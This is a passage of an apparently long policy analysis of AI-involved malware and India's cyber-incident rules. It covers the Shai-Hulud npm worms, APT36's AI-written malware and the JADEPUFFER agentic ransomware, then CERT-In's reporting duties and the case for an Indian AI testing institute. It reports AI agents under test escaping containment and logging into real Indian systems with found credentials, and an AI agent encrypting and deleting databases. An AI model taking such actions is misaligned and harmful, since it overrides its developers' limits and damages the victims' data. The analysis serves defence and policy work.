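In 2017, nine years before the New Indian Express column, the New York Times reported a claim by the security company Darktrace that it had found malware in India that learned as it spread. Business Standard reprinted the article. According to Darktrace, the malware studied how employees used their company's network and imitated them to stay hidden. Darktrace said the malware had done no damage when it was found.

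Darktrace called this behaviour "early indicators" of AI. The New York Times said the malware was not fully AI-driven, a qualification The National Law Review attributed to Darktrace's researchers in its summary of a Wall Street Journal blog post. The same summary described the technique as rudimentary machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following only hand-written rules. The malware can't have used a language model like those that run today's agents, because OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until 2018.

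The word "spread" is also vague here. Intruders often move malware through a company's network themselves, one machine at a time, and it is unclear from the article whether this program copied itself.

Nobody outside Darktrace appears to have confirmed the finding. The New York Times article names neither the victim nor the malware, and its account of the program's behaviour comes entirely from Darktrace, so other researchers had little to check. Darktrace also had a commercial interest in the story. Its main product, as OpenGov Asia described it, uses AI to defend networks, and the company had recently expanded into India, so news of AI malware at an Indian firm advertised the product. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

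Nicole Eagan, then Darktrace's chief executive, said new AI attacks might appear in India first because it was an ideal testing ground. The article's best support for this is the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The security company Symantec later found the same method in attacks on banks in 31 countries. The theft suggests that attackers try out methods where defences are weaker, but it did not involve AI.

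If Darktrace was right in every detail, this malware matches the New Indian Express's summary line more closely than anything CERT-In reported in October 2026, because it was harmful, spread, used some AI and was in India. But this case has the weakest evidence, and the newspaper is very unlikely to have meant it, since it wrote "recently".

### AI-written malware aimed at the Indian government

APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, is a hacking group based in Pakistan that has spied on Indian government bodies and diplomatic missions for years. In March 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that the group was using AI to produce malware in bulk (Mitchell, 2026, *Bitdefender warns of AI 'vibeware' targeting India*). Bitdefender calls this malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI model write a program and accepting the code with little checking.

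Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues found in *APT36* that the main victims were the Indian government and its embassies in several countries. The attackers sought army personnel records, diplomatic papers and documents on defence strategy. They also targeted the Afghan government and some private businesses.

Bitdefender has only medium confidence that APT36 was responsible. Its evidence is mainly the attackers' tools, a mix of free and commercial programs that the group has used before. Other hackers can get most of these. A stronger clue is a less common program, used to load other malware, that had appeared in earlier campaigns. Some clues suggest that someone else was responsible, such as a folder on a developer's computer with the common Indian name "Kumar", but Schipor and colleagues think the attackers probably planted that one to mislead investigators.

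There is stronger evidence that AI helped write the malware. Project files contained traces of code editors with built-in AI, which are hard to explain otherwise. The programs were also full of emojis, which AI models often put in the messages a program displays, though emojis alone would be weak evidence.

The group produced new variants every day, some in rarely used programming languages. AI makes it easy to translate a program into a language its developer barely knows, and some security software is worse at detecting malware written in rarely used languages. Most of the identified victims had several different malicious programs on their machines, so removing one did not end the attackers' access.

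Much of the code was poor. One program collected passwords from web browsers but could not send them anywhere, because its developers had left a placeholder where the address should have been. Another was supposed to report whether an infected computer was still online, but the check reset the record, so the program always reported that the computer was online. The same program seems designed to have one infected machine keep a list of all the others, but it gave the machines no way to share the information. Schipor and colleagues call the change in APT36's methods a technical regression.

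They also make clear that people, not the AI that wrote these programs, did the hacking. Once the malware had opened a way in, the attackers connected to the victim's computer and typed commands, often with mistakes.

None of the programs in Bitdefender's report spreads by itself. The researchers believe the attackers delivered them by email, and describe no component that copies itself to another machine. Computer Weekly's *APT36 unleashes AI-generated ‘vibeware’ to flood targets* nevertheless called the operation an "AI-assisted malware propagation campaign". That is accurate if "propagation" means that people distributed the malware, but it would be wrong to call the malware "self-propagating".

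### Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through shared code

Real worms were also spreading in 2026. The most persistent was Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*. It first appeared in 2025 on npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of ready-made code.

When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials. If it finds one that lets the programmer publish packages on npm, it uses that credential to publish infected versions of those packages. When other programmers install them, the worm does the same on their computers. Shai-Hulud isn't quite as independent as WannaCry, because a person or program has to install each infected package. But companies' computers install packages automatically all day, and no attacker has to direct the worm from one victim to the next.

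The largest outbreak described here began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over an account belonging to a maintainer of keyv, a package that programs use to store data, and released a variant called ChainDrop. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counted more than 400 infected packages. According to IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*, the security company Aikido counted 444 packages in 1,381 versions, with a combined total of over two billion downloads a month.

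Those download counts don't measure infections, because they cover a whole month and include clean versions, and many projects keep using an older version until somebody updates it. Still, keyv alone had more than 600 million downloads in July, or around 800,000 an hour, so an infected version could reach many computers before anyone removed it.

Elastic also had direct evidence of self-copying. The worm's main file had one name in the packages the attackers infected and another in those the worm spread to afterwards, so investigators could tell the first generation from later ones.

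Fast detection can keep an outbreak small. On 8 October the worm appeared in a package from Tensorlake, which runs AI agents in isolated environments. Researchers spotted it about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package has around 12,000 downloads a week, so at its average rate only about 13 people or machines would have downloaded it by then. But a month earlier, a form of the worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning after 111 days without a sighting, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026).

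The worm has become harder to trace to one group. TeamPCP, the group behind it, published its source code in May 2026. The code was soon removed, but other people had probably copied it by then. On 9 June an unknown person published the supposedly complete code of a similar worm, Miasma. Dataminr (2026), which tracks security threats, linked Miasma to the disabling of 73 Microsoft code repositories and the infection of 89 npm packages, 32 of them from the software company Red Hat, in less than two weeks.

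Reports on these worms often mention AI, but they don't describe it as directing them. ChainDrop steals credentials for AI services, and it can start when a programmer opens an infected project in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Miasma's published code targets 15 AI coding agents. ChainDrop also labels its changes to other people's code with the author name "claude", presumably because programmers are used to seeing Claude's contributions. The label doesn't prove that Claude was involved, and neither did the same word in the Tencent Cloud case.

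AI may have helped to write some of Miasma's code. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Just Went Open Source. Here’s What’s Actually Inside It* gives this as an impression, which is weak evidence. Even if AI did help, that would not make Miasma an AI worm.

In February 2026, researchers described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm of the same type. It steals credentials and spreads through npm, but it also contains a component meant to have an AI model on the victim's own computer rewrite the worm's code. According to Endor Labs, the component was switched off in every sample. SC Media reported that the security company Socket took this as a sign that the developers were still testing. Even if switched on, the component would have changed the worm's appearance to make it harder to recognise, and nothing in either account suggests that the model would have chosen victims or methods. Still, this seems to be the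 closest anyone has come to finding a self-spreading program with a working AI component outside a laboratory.

There appears to be no public count of Indian victims for any of these worms. India has one of the world's largest software industries and its programmers use npm, so there have very probably been infections there. If so, self-propagating malware has reached India, though AI does not control it.

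### Kimwolf

The count of two million devices in Kimwolf, the botnet behind Anthropic's estimate, is worldwide and doesn't show how many were in India.

The size of a botnet does not show that its malware is a worm, either. Infected devices may search for new victims and pass the malware on, as Mirai's did, but the people who run a botnet can also find and infect devices from their own servers. Anthropic's researchers did not suggest that an AI model had collected the devices.

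### JADEPUFFER, an AI agent that held data to ransom

Shai-Hulud spreads without AI in control. In the JADEPUFFER case, an AI agent does seem to have been in control, but it doesn't seem to have spread. The security company Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for whoever runs the agent. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Sysdig's Michael Clark described the attack on 1 July as the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model carried out the whole operation.

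The agent first entered a server running software for building AI applications, and from there attacked a second server, which held a company's working databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases. It had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once without saving it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

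Sysdig did not see the agent's instructions or the model behind it, so it inferred from the agent's behaviour that an AI was in control. Its best evidence is that after one failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to identify the fault and send a correction aimed at it. An ordinary script can retry quickly, but only in ways its developer anticipated, and a person would have needed longer. The agent also wrote comments explaining why it had picked each target, which people rarely do in code they will use once, and it reacted to ordinary written text it found on the first server. The same habits appear in more than 600 separate batches of code, which makes Sysdig's conclusion convincing.

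It is less clear that the AI did everything. The agent entered the second server with an administrator's password, and Clark writes that Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. If a person supplied it, that person had already chosen the victim and given the agent access. The agent's claim to have saved a copy of the data before deleting it is also unverified.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected that many reports had lost sight of the human operator. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Walton argued that a person directs the model and that this person is unskilled, since a competent extortionist would have kept the key and given a payment address. The point about the key is fair, but the ransom note did contain a Bitcoin address. That address appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation,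 so the model may have remembered it. It is also a real account that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and Clark leaves open whether it belongs to the operator.

Walton is right about who is responsible, but an AI model could still have chosen the steps. Papernot told AFP that a person would launch an AI worm too, so the comparison depends on what happens after the launch. In this case, the agent seems to have made most of the decisions.

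On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent had returned to the same first server with a new program that locks about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimates that replacing one such model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. This time the program was built to let the operator unlock the files after payment, which suggests that somebody had learned from the first attempt.

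The new program can't use a network, so it can't copy itself to another machine, and the agent had to transfer it. Neither of Sysdig's reports describes the agent installing a copy of itself anywhere, although it moved from one server to another and left a task on the first that contacted the attackers every half hour. As at Hugging Face, that task preserved access but did not create a second agent.

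Some details suggest that the first server was a decoy set up to attract attackers. Clark mentions a "jail" where the agent's files ended up and text that somebody had planted for the agent to read. A decoy would explain how Sysdig could record so much. It would also mean that the second report, which concerns the same server, does not show that any company lost an AI model. The database server in the first report was somebody's real system, although Clark does not name its owner or country.

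All of this depends on Sysdig's account. Brandefense (2026), another security company, noted that no other research team had reported the case. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, but, unlike Darktrace in 2017, it published long extracts of the attacker's code, which other specialists can examine.

### The four questions for these cases

| Malware | Made to do harm? | Copied itself? | AI model chose its steps while it ran? | Outside a laboratory? |
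|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Yes | None reported | Designed to, from a fixed menu | No attack seen |
| Darktrace's 2017 find | Yes | Unclear | In part, on Darktrace's word | Yes, on Darktrace's word |
| APT36's programs | Yes | None reported | No, people gave the orders | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop and Miasma | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes | Yes | No, its AI component was off | Yes |
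| Kimwolf | Yes | Not established | None reported | Yes |
| JADEPUFFER's agent | Yes | None reported | Largely | Yes |

Neither Shai-Hulud nor JADEPUFFER's agent is an AI worm, because Shai-Hulud does not use a language model and the agent does not spread by itself. Shai-Hulud's developers have little to gain from adding a model, even if that might seem a small step now that the code of two npm worms is public. Every programmer who publishes on npm has the same kind of credential for the same registry, so one fixed method works on all of them, in seconds and at no cost, and a model would only slow the worm down.

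JADEPUFFER's operator uses an AI agent, which is useful against company servers because each one is different, but every copy of the agent would need access to a model. Many of the servers the operator attacks hold keys to commercial AI services, and the agent looked for those keys as soon as it got in. Sysdig did not report that the agent used any of them to run more agents.

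## How India monitors and investigates such intrusions

CERT-In usually learns of an incident because somebody reports it, since it does not monitor private companies' networks. It sometimes hunts for intruders itself, as it did with the criminal campaign against Indian firms. Because CERT-In relies mostly on reports, the law deals mainly with who must report, how fast, and which records they must keep.

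### CERT-In's powers

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 makes CERT-In the national agency for cyber incidents. The agency collects and analyses information, issues warnings, takes emergency measures and coordinates the response. Under subsection (6), it can demand information from companies, data centres and "any other person", and give them binding directions.

CERT-In used this power on 28 April 2022 to issue standing rules. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies and government bodies to:

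- report 20 types of incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them or hearing of them from someone else;
- keep logs, the automatic records of events such as logins, for a rolling 180 days, and hand them over with an incident report or on demand;
- set their computers' clocks to a common standard, so that investigators can put events on different machines in order;
- give CERT-In whatever information or help it orders after an incident, in close to real time if necessary.

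Data centres and cloud companies must also record who their customers are and which internet addresses they use, and keep those records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

In 2022 the maximum penalty for disobeying CERT-In's directions was a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees, or both. CERT-In gave those figures in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, where it also said it would use the power to penalise reasonably and only against deliberate breaches. The FAQs explain how CERT-In interprets its rules, but they include a note that they are not a legal document.

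### What organisations must report

The 20 types include unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches, and attacks with malicious code such as a worm. An organisation must report a break-in whether a person or an AI agent carried it out, because these categories depend only on what happened. The list also has an entry for artificial intelligence, but the FAQs explain that it covers attacks on AI systems, such as feeding a model deceptive data to make it malfunction.

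They also define a worm as a standalone program that "replicates itself in order to spread to other computers". This definition covers AI worms, so India would not need a new law to require victims to report them.

The six-hour deadline for reporting incidents to CERT-In is very short, and the law firm Linklaters, in *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, expected organisations to miss it often. CERT-In has softened the deadline by letting organisations report what they know and send the rest later. Its FAQs also limit the six-hour rule to more serious cases, which include data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and danger to human life. An agent reading customers' personal records would probably count as a data breach.

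The FAQs also cover contractors like the IT services firm in Noida. If an attack on a contractor's servers exposes a client's data, whichever company notices must report it. The two can't agree by contract that only one of them will report, and a confidentiality clause doesn't excuse either of them.

### Does the duty reach a foreign AI company?

By CERT-In's own reading, its directions probably cover foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both serve Indian users. The directions apply to any company that notices an incident, not only to the victim. The FAQs extend them to "any entity whatsoever" and refer to sections 1 and 75 of the Act, under which Indian law can cover an offence committed abroad if it involves a computer in India. DSK Legal, an Indian law firm, concludes that CERT-In may demand information from companies outside the country that serve Indian users.

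A developer could still argue that it had no duty to report. The 2013 rules behind the directions, as CERT-In summarises them, put the duty on organisations "affected by" an incident, and a company whose agent broke into someone else's system is not affected in the ordinary sense. Section 75 also concerns offences and contraventions, and while the intrusion plainly involved a computer in India, it is less obvious that failing to send a report from California did.

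CERT-In's wording in October supports the developers' side, because it called the AI companies' reports "voluntary disclosures". That would be an odd description of reports the law already required within six hours. But CERT-In may have used the term to encourage other companies to come forward. Nobody has published when the developers found and reported the intrusions, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have met the deadline.

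The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or someone tells it, so a victim that doesn't yet know has missed no deadline. In its FAQs, CERT-In responded to a question about long-undetected incidents by saying that organisations need suitable security controls, but it set no time limit for detection. For the Indian organisations in the October test cases, the six hours therefore began only when they heard from a developer or CERT-In.

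The reporting rule gives companies an incentive to monitor their systems less closely, because closer monitoring finds more incidents they have to report, and they can comply with the rule even if they detect nothing.

### Warnings and exercises before October

CERT-In had been warning about AI for months before the October advisory. On 26 April 2026 it issued a high-severity advisory, CIAD-2026-0020, on frontier models, the most capable available. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* reports that the advisory named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples of models that could find software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks by themselves.

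CERT-In's advice was mostly standard. It told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, divide their networks into sections, require a second proof of identity besides a password, and patch faster, according to Tech2's *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs, organisations and individuals*.

Kailashika Verma of the Indian non-profit CyberPeace wrote in *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) that the advisory concentrated on defence and did not fully address who is responsible when an attack is automated. The test incidents six months later raised that question, since the developers had not intended the intrusions and the victims had left the credentials exposed.

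On 25 May CERT-In followed with a 38-page guide, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It sets out a 60-day programme of improvements and unusually short times for fixing flaws:

| Type of flaw | Time to fix or contain it |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it affects an internet-facing or vital system | 12 hours where feasible |
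| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already use it, and it affects an internal system | 1 day, unless other protections are in place |
| Critical, on an important internal system | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

If no patch exists, the organisation should isolate the system, restrict access or switch off the faulty feature until one does. CERT-In calls these times "indicative" and does not specify in the table whether they start when the flaw is published or when the organisation finds it on its own machines. A company that doesn't know what software it has could find the flaw weeks after publication.

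This speed would help against something like the Toronto worm, but not against the test agents in India, which relied on exposed credentials. CERT-In makes other recommendations in the blueprint that are more relevant to those agents: safer storage of passwords and keys, regular reviews of who has access to what, and software that looks for unusual behaviour by users and accounts.

CERT-In then held ten exercises in June and July on resilience against AI-driven threats. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, told the lower house of Parliament that 1,470 people from 345 organisations took part, according to ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). They came from sectors including power, telecoms, banking, transport and health. That is about four people per organisation, enough to teach a security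 team how to respond, but the 345 organisations are a tiny part of the Indian economy. ANI's report does not include the teams' results.

Prasada also said that CERT-In uses AI to find malicious web domains and phishing, tests public-facing systems for weaknesses, and runs an automated platform for sharing warnings with organisations. Looking for malicious domains and phishing would not catch an agent that logs in with a real password, because the agent needs neither a fake website nor a deceptive email. Testing public-facing systems might help more if the tests include a search for exposed credentials.

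### What the October advisory asks for

The October advisory was the first of these documents to give AI developers a substantial list of their own, at least in the published accounts. It also told organisations how to keep agents out. NDTV and Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* between them give most of the requests, which differ a good deal in legal force:

| Request | Addressed to | Binding? |
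|---|---|---|
| Isolate tests, blocking every network connection not specifically allowed | AI developers | No |
| Use synthetic credentials in tests instead of real ones | AI developers | No |
| Monitor agents in real time | AI developers | No |
| Promptly tell CERT-In if an agent touches a real system | AI developers | Not as advice, but the 2022 directions probably require it |
| Promptly tell the affected organisation | AI developers | No |
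| Find and replace exposed credentials, including those in old versions of code | Organisations | No |
| Narrow permissions and shut down unused connections | Organisations | No |
| Keep logs for at least 180 days | Organisations | Yes, under the 2022 directions |
| Report incidents within six hours | Organisations | Yes, under the 2022 directions |

The most important request to developers is to isolate their agents, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't enter anybody's live system. But isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face attack and in Anthropic's three incidents, so developers also need to test it from inside the isolated environment before they start an agent.

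Synthetic credentials, which are made-up passwords and keys that don't work on any real system, would help less in cases like the Indian ones. They prevent an agent from doing outside damage with the credentials its developer supplied, but the agent can still find real ones itself.

Live monitoring shortens an intrusion that has already begun. In the Indian cases, it could have let a developer stop an agent at its first login and tell the owner that day.

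Replacing exposed credentials would have helped organisations most, because a leaked password is harmless once it no longer works. CERT-In also wants organisations to treat a system as compromised after an intrusion until specialists have "forensically cleared" it, that is, examined it and found no way for the attacker to get back in. This would have reduced the repeated attacks in the criminal campaign.

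The advisory also covers Indian companies that use their own AI agents. They should give each run of an agent a separate, short-lived identity with few permissions. A stolen identity will then soon be useless, and the logs will show which run did what.

CERT-In could turn some of this advice into orders, because section 70B(6) lets it direct a particular company to act. None of the published accounts mentions such an order to an AI developer.

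### The November audit guidelines

On 4 November CERT-In published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* explains that the deadline builds on the 2022 directions, but some coverage, including that article's headline, made the guidelines sound like a new law.

Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that the guidelines apply to all AI developers, including the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, but legally bind only the auditors CERT-In has approved. An official told the newspaper they are "for auditors to use" when examining a large company's AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) found no legal basis, start date or penalty in the document.

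The guidelines could still matter in practice. An auditor will sort each AI system into one of four risk levels and examine those at the higher levels more often and in more depth. The guidelines call for 180 days of logs, with matching timestamps across all parts of a system, and a traceable record of the prompts given to it. An investigator would want both after an agent misbehaved. But a company that needs no such audit, or a developer abroad that never hires an Indian auditor, has little reason to follow the guidelines.

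### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has proposed a separate duty to report AI failures. According to Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), TRAI's draft guidelines of 30 October cover licensed telecom companies that use AI, or plan to use it, in their networks or services.

Each company would need a board-approved AI policy and a committee, headed by a senior executive, to oversee its AI systems. The company would be responsible for what those systems do, even if it bought them from someone else. It would also keep a central record of AI incidents, sort them into four levels of severity, and report those rated critical or high to TRAI.

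Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* says that TRAI has not defined the levels or set a deadline for reports. One company could therefore rate an event "high" and report it, while another could rate the same event "moderate" and not report it.

Comments on the draft were due by 27 November. The day before, TRAI extended the deadline to 4 December at the request of some who wanted to comment, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm*. The draft is not binding, and TRAI can still change it.

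The journalist Soumyarendra Barik wrote in The Indian Express that CERT-In's October findings strengthen the case for such safeguards. They do in a general way, but the draft would not have covered those incidents because it deals with a telecom company's own AI. The agents in October belonged to outside developers and, as far as anyone has said, entered firms in other industries. If OpenAI's agent broke into an Indian telecom network, the telecom company would report it to CERT-In under the 2022 directions, like any other intrusion.

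Unlike CERT-In's rules, the draft would require companies to record incidents that happen during tests they run. A similar duty on AI developers would closely fit the October cases. An official told Hindustan Times, in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, that the IT ministry's planned framework would set only general principles, so the ministry may leave such details to individual regulators.

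### An agent with a valid password

An invented case shows how the rules would work together. On 1 March, an AI agent under test in the United States gets stuck on a task and searches the internet for help. It finds the password to an Indian delivery company's customer database in an old version of some public code. It logs in at 2:10 a.m. Indian time, reads 4,000 records and disconnects after 15 minutes.

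The delivery company's logs should show the login, the account, the time and the internet address it came from. In its FAQs, CERT-In asks organisations to record successful events as well as failed ones, which is essential here because the agent never entered a wrong password. If the database also logs its queries, the company can see which records the agent read. But the logs won't show that an AI logged in, or why, and the address may belong to a cloud service with many thousands of customers.

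The agent's login triggers no alarm because the password is correct. The company could have caught the agent only by looking for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new country or an account that suddenly reads thousands of records at night. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix told Aryan that businesses should demand proof that their defences can detect misuse of a valid credential. Trellix sells such defences, but his advice applies to this case.

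**The developer's records** contain almost everything the logs lack. They show where the agent found the password, each command it gave and the data that came back. If the developer keeps the model's chain of thought, they may also show whether the agent realised that the database was real. But somebody has to review them, and a reviewer who sees only an IP address may not realise that it leads to a company in India. The developer also can't tell who else has used the same password.

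CERT-In learns of the intrusion only when one of the two companies reports it. It can then do what neither company can: order the delivery company to hand over its logs, ask the developer for its records, and compare them minute by minute, which is why the directions require accurate clocks. If the developer's records show 4,000 customers' details and the logs show 9,000, either the developer has missed something or a second intruder has used the password. CERT-In can also warn other organisations that have made the same mistake.

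Suppose the developer reviews its March tests late and tells CERT-In on 15 September. The delivery company has to keep its logs for only 180 days, so it could have deleted the logs from 1 March by 28 August. It must now report the incident within six hours, but it may have no logs left to check. If so, CERT-In and the customers have to rely on the developer's account of what its own agent did.

The chain therefore has two weak points, the missing alarm and the late review. Keeping logs longer would help with the late review, but storage costs money and old logs contain sensitive information. It would be cheaper for developers to check their tests within days. CERT-In has asked for live monitoring, which would achieve this, but its request is only advisory.

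If the intruder were a criminal rather than the test agent, there would be no developer's report, and CERT-In would have to start from the internet address. If the address led to a server rented in India, the hosting company should have the customer's name on file, though criminals often give false names. The attackers in the October campaign had tools on servers in several countries, and CERT-In would need help from foreign companies or governments to investigate those abroad.

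### If the intruder were a worm

The same system would have a better chance of recognising a worm, because CERT-In would receive reports from many victims. A single company would see only that an unfamiliar program had attacked it from some address, but CERT-In could notice that the address belonged to a company that had reported the same program the day before. Such evidence would distinguish a worm from a series of attacks by one group.

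Whether a six-hour reporting deadline is short enough depends on how fast the worm spreads. The Toronto worm took days to spread, so reports within six hours would leave plenty of time to warn others. At the doubling rate in Palisade's simulator, which is an upper limit, one copy would become around 110 in six hours.

A worm on household devices, like the one Anthropic's researchers described, would largely escape CERT-In's reporting rules. Attacks on connected devices are reportable, but the rules do not apply to individual citizens. A family with an infected television box has no duty to tell CERT-In and would probably never know about the infection. Its internet provider must report the infection, but only after noticing it.

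## Should India build its own capacity to test AI models?

CERT-In learned of the test incidents only because AI companies reported them. For Ravindran and Joshi, this dependence is the main reason India needs its own capacity to test, monitor and investigate AI systems. The argument in their October column runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that build and run AI agents hold the records of what the agents did.
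2. If nobody else has such records, a country depends on those companies' good faith to find incidents and to report them.
3. Even if every company reported every incident, that would not amount to a sound security strategy, because one class of institutions would carry the whole burden.
4. India therefore needs capacity of its own.

However, outsiders can also monitor agents without a developer's records or help. Hugging Face detected its intruders by itself, and the Swarmchasers used public data to trace the fleet on Tencent Cloud, a case the column itself cites. These examples strengthen the conclusion, but such monitoring has limits, since the Swarmchasers could not establish which model the agents used.

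Ravindran and Joshi say little about why full disclosure would fall short. One reason, suggested by the October incidents, is that an agent has already read the data by the time its developer reports the intrusion. Another is that criminals don't report their intrusions.

The conclusion covers evaluation, monitoring and investigation, which are different jobs. Evaluation means measuring what a model can do, ideally before its release. Monitoring means looking for agents while they are active, and investigation means establishing afterwards what they did. Better monitoring could have caught the agents in India, and investigators with more capacity could have checked the developers' accounts. Evaluation would probably have changed little, because the developers were still testing the models when the intrusions happened. Most of the activity at Hugging Face likewise came from an unreleased model,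 which an Indian institute could have tested only with OpenAI's permission.

An institute that tests models would still help indirectly. It could tell CERT-In what current agents can do. Its staff would also learn to read the long records that agents leave, work that few people anywhere have experience with.

### The September column

In September, Ravindran and Joshi argued that the public debate about Hugging Face focused too much on whether the agents "went rogue" or merely did what their training rewarded. They wanted to know why OpenAI was running such agents in an environment that could not contain them. They looked for an economic explanation and pointed to the capital that companies had raised on the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

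They also noted that measuring a model's full abilities requires switching off its safeguards. An Indian institute would have to do the same, and if it tested hacking skills with looser containment than the Toronto team's, it could cause the next incident itself.

The September column made three demands, and the one for independent checks on AI systems is closest to the October proposal. Ravindran and Joshi considered India's governance guidelines well thought out but wanted "an operational layer of experts" to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems full-time.

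The column also demanded tiered access, which usually means that only vetted users get the most capable models. This would not have stopped the test agents, because developers always have access to their own models. It would not have stopped the criminals either, since they used free tools.

On the demand for compulsory reporting, IT ministry sources said in September that a duty to report such incidents already exists, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). But it is unclear whether the duty covers a foreign developer whose agent breaks into an Indian company. A rule that expressly covered developers' own tests would settle this.

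### What India has so far

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and regulators. Sachdeva describes the approach as voluntary in *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption*. In April 2026 the IT ministry set up two bodies that the guidelines had recommended, a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise on technology and policy, according to Mint's *AI governance*. Neither body is responsible for testing models.

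Testing AI models would fall to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The ministry announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub linking the government with companies and research institutions, and advertised for a director 16 months later. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, said the institute was still not running at the start of October 2026. It also said no Indian body exists solely to test the models released to Indian users, whether foreign or Indian companies built them. In November, Mint reported that efforts to get the institute running were still under way.

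There appear to be no published figures for the institute's budget or staff, and no published tests. Its parent programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) to spend over five years. Computing capacity accounts for 44 per cent of this and developing Indian models for 19 per cent, according to figures in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

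India seems to lack skilled staff and a decision to start. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the delay, since Sachdeva writes that the Mission spent only about 800 crore of the 2,000 crore rupees it received for 2025–26, after which the government halved its allocation. The Mission also had more than 45,000 GPUs available for shared use by June 2026, and the Toronto team needed only 30 for its worm experiments.

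CERT-In has gone further by itself. According to *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026), it opened an "AI war room" in July, where staff look for weaknesses using models with 60 to 70 per cent of the capability of leading ones such as Claude Mythos. S Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, called this a "dry run" for the day India gets the leading models. Krishnan did not say how the ministry arrived at the percentage. The war room is useful preparation, but it exists to protect Indian systems and does not publish independent assessments of models.

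Universities do some of the remaining work. Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI studies how to measure AI systems and held an industry conference on the subject the day the column appeared, according to Business News This Week's *IIT Madras’ Wadhwani School of Data Science & AI* (2026). Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur has pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models (Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)). Benchmarks in Indian languages would be worth having because foreign institutes are unlikely to prioritize them, but they would do little to stop an agent with a stolen password.

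### The consultation paper

On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that a consultation paper on regulating AI would appear the following month. It would cover safety, cybersecurity, and AI's benefits and harms, Vaishnaw said in Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Until then, the government had maintained that existing laws and voluntary rules were enough.

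The ministry had not published the paper by early December. An official told Hindustan Times that the text had to keep changing because of new developments, most recently in advanced models and encryption. Neither of the two officials who spoke to the newspaper gave a release date.

Most of what is known about MeitY's planned AI consultation paper comes from officials and unnamed sources. The paper will probably cover who should regulate AI, how to assign responsibility for harm, and what safeguards to require, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. Officials expect to leave the detailed rules to each industry's regulator and much of the implementation to companies.

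NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, published on 16 November, is the most relevant report for the column's argument. Its sources said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Tests before launch appear only in the headline, so it is unclear how firm that idea is. The public might get 60 days to comment, and the government was considering legislation in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually starts around the end of January. A 60-day consultation on a paper released in mid-December would run until mid-February, so that timetable already looks tight.

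A requirement to test models before launch would be a better reason for India to build a testing institute than anything in the October incidents. If India requires such tests, someone other than the developer has to run them or at least check the results. Otherwise the regulator would have to accept whatever the developer submitted, which is the dependence that Ravindran and Joshi want to end.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

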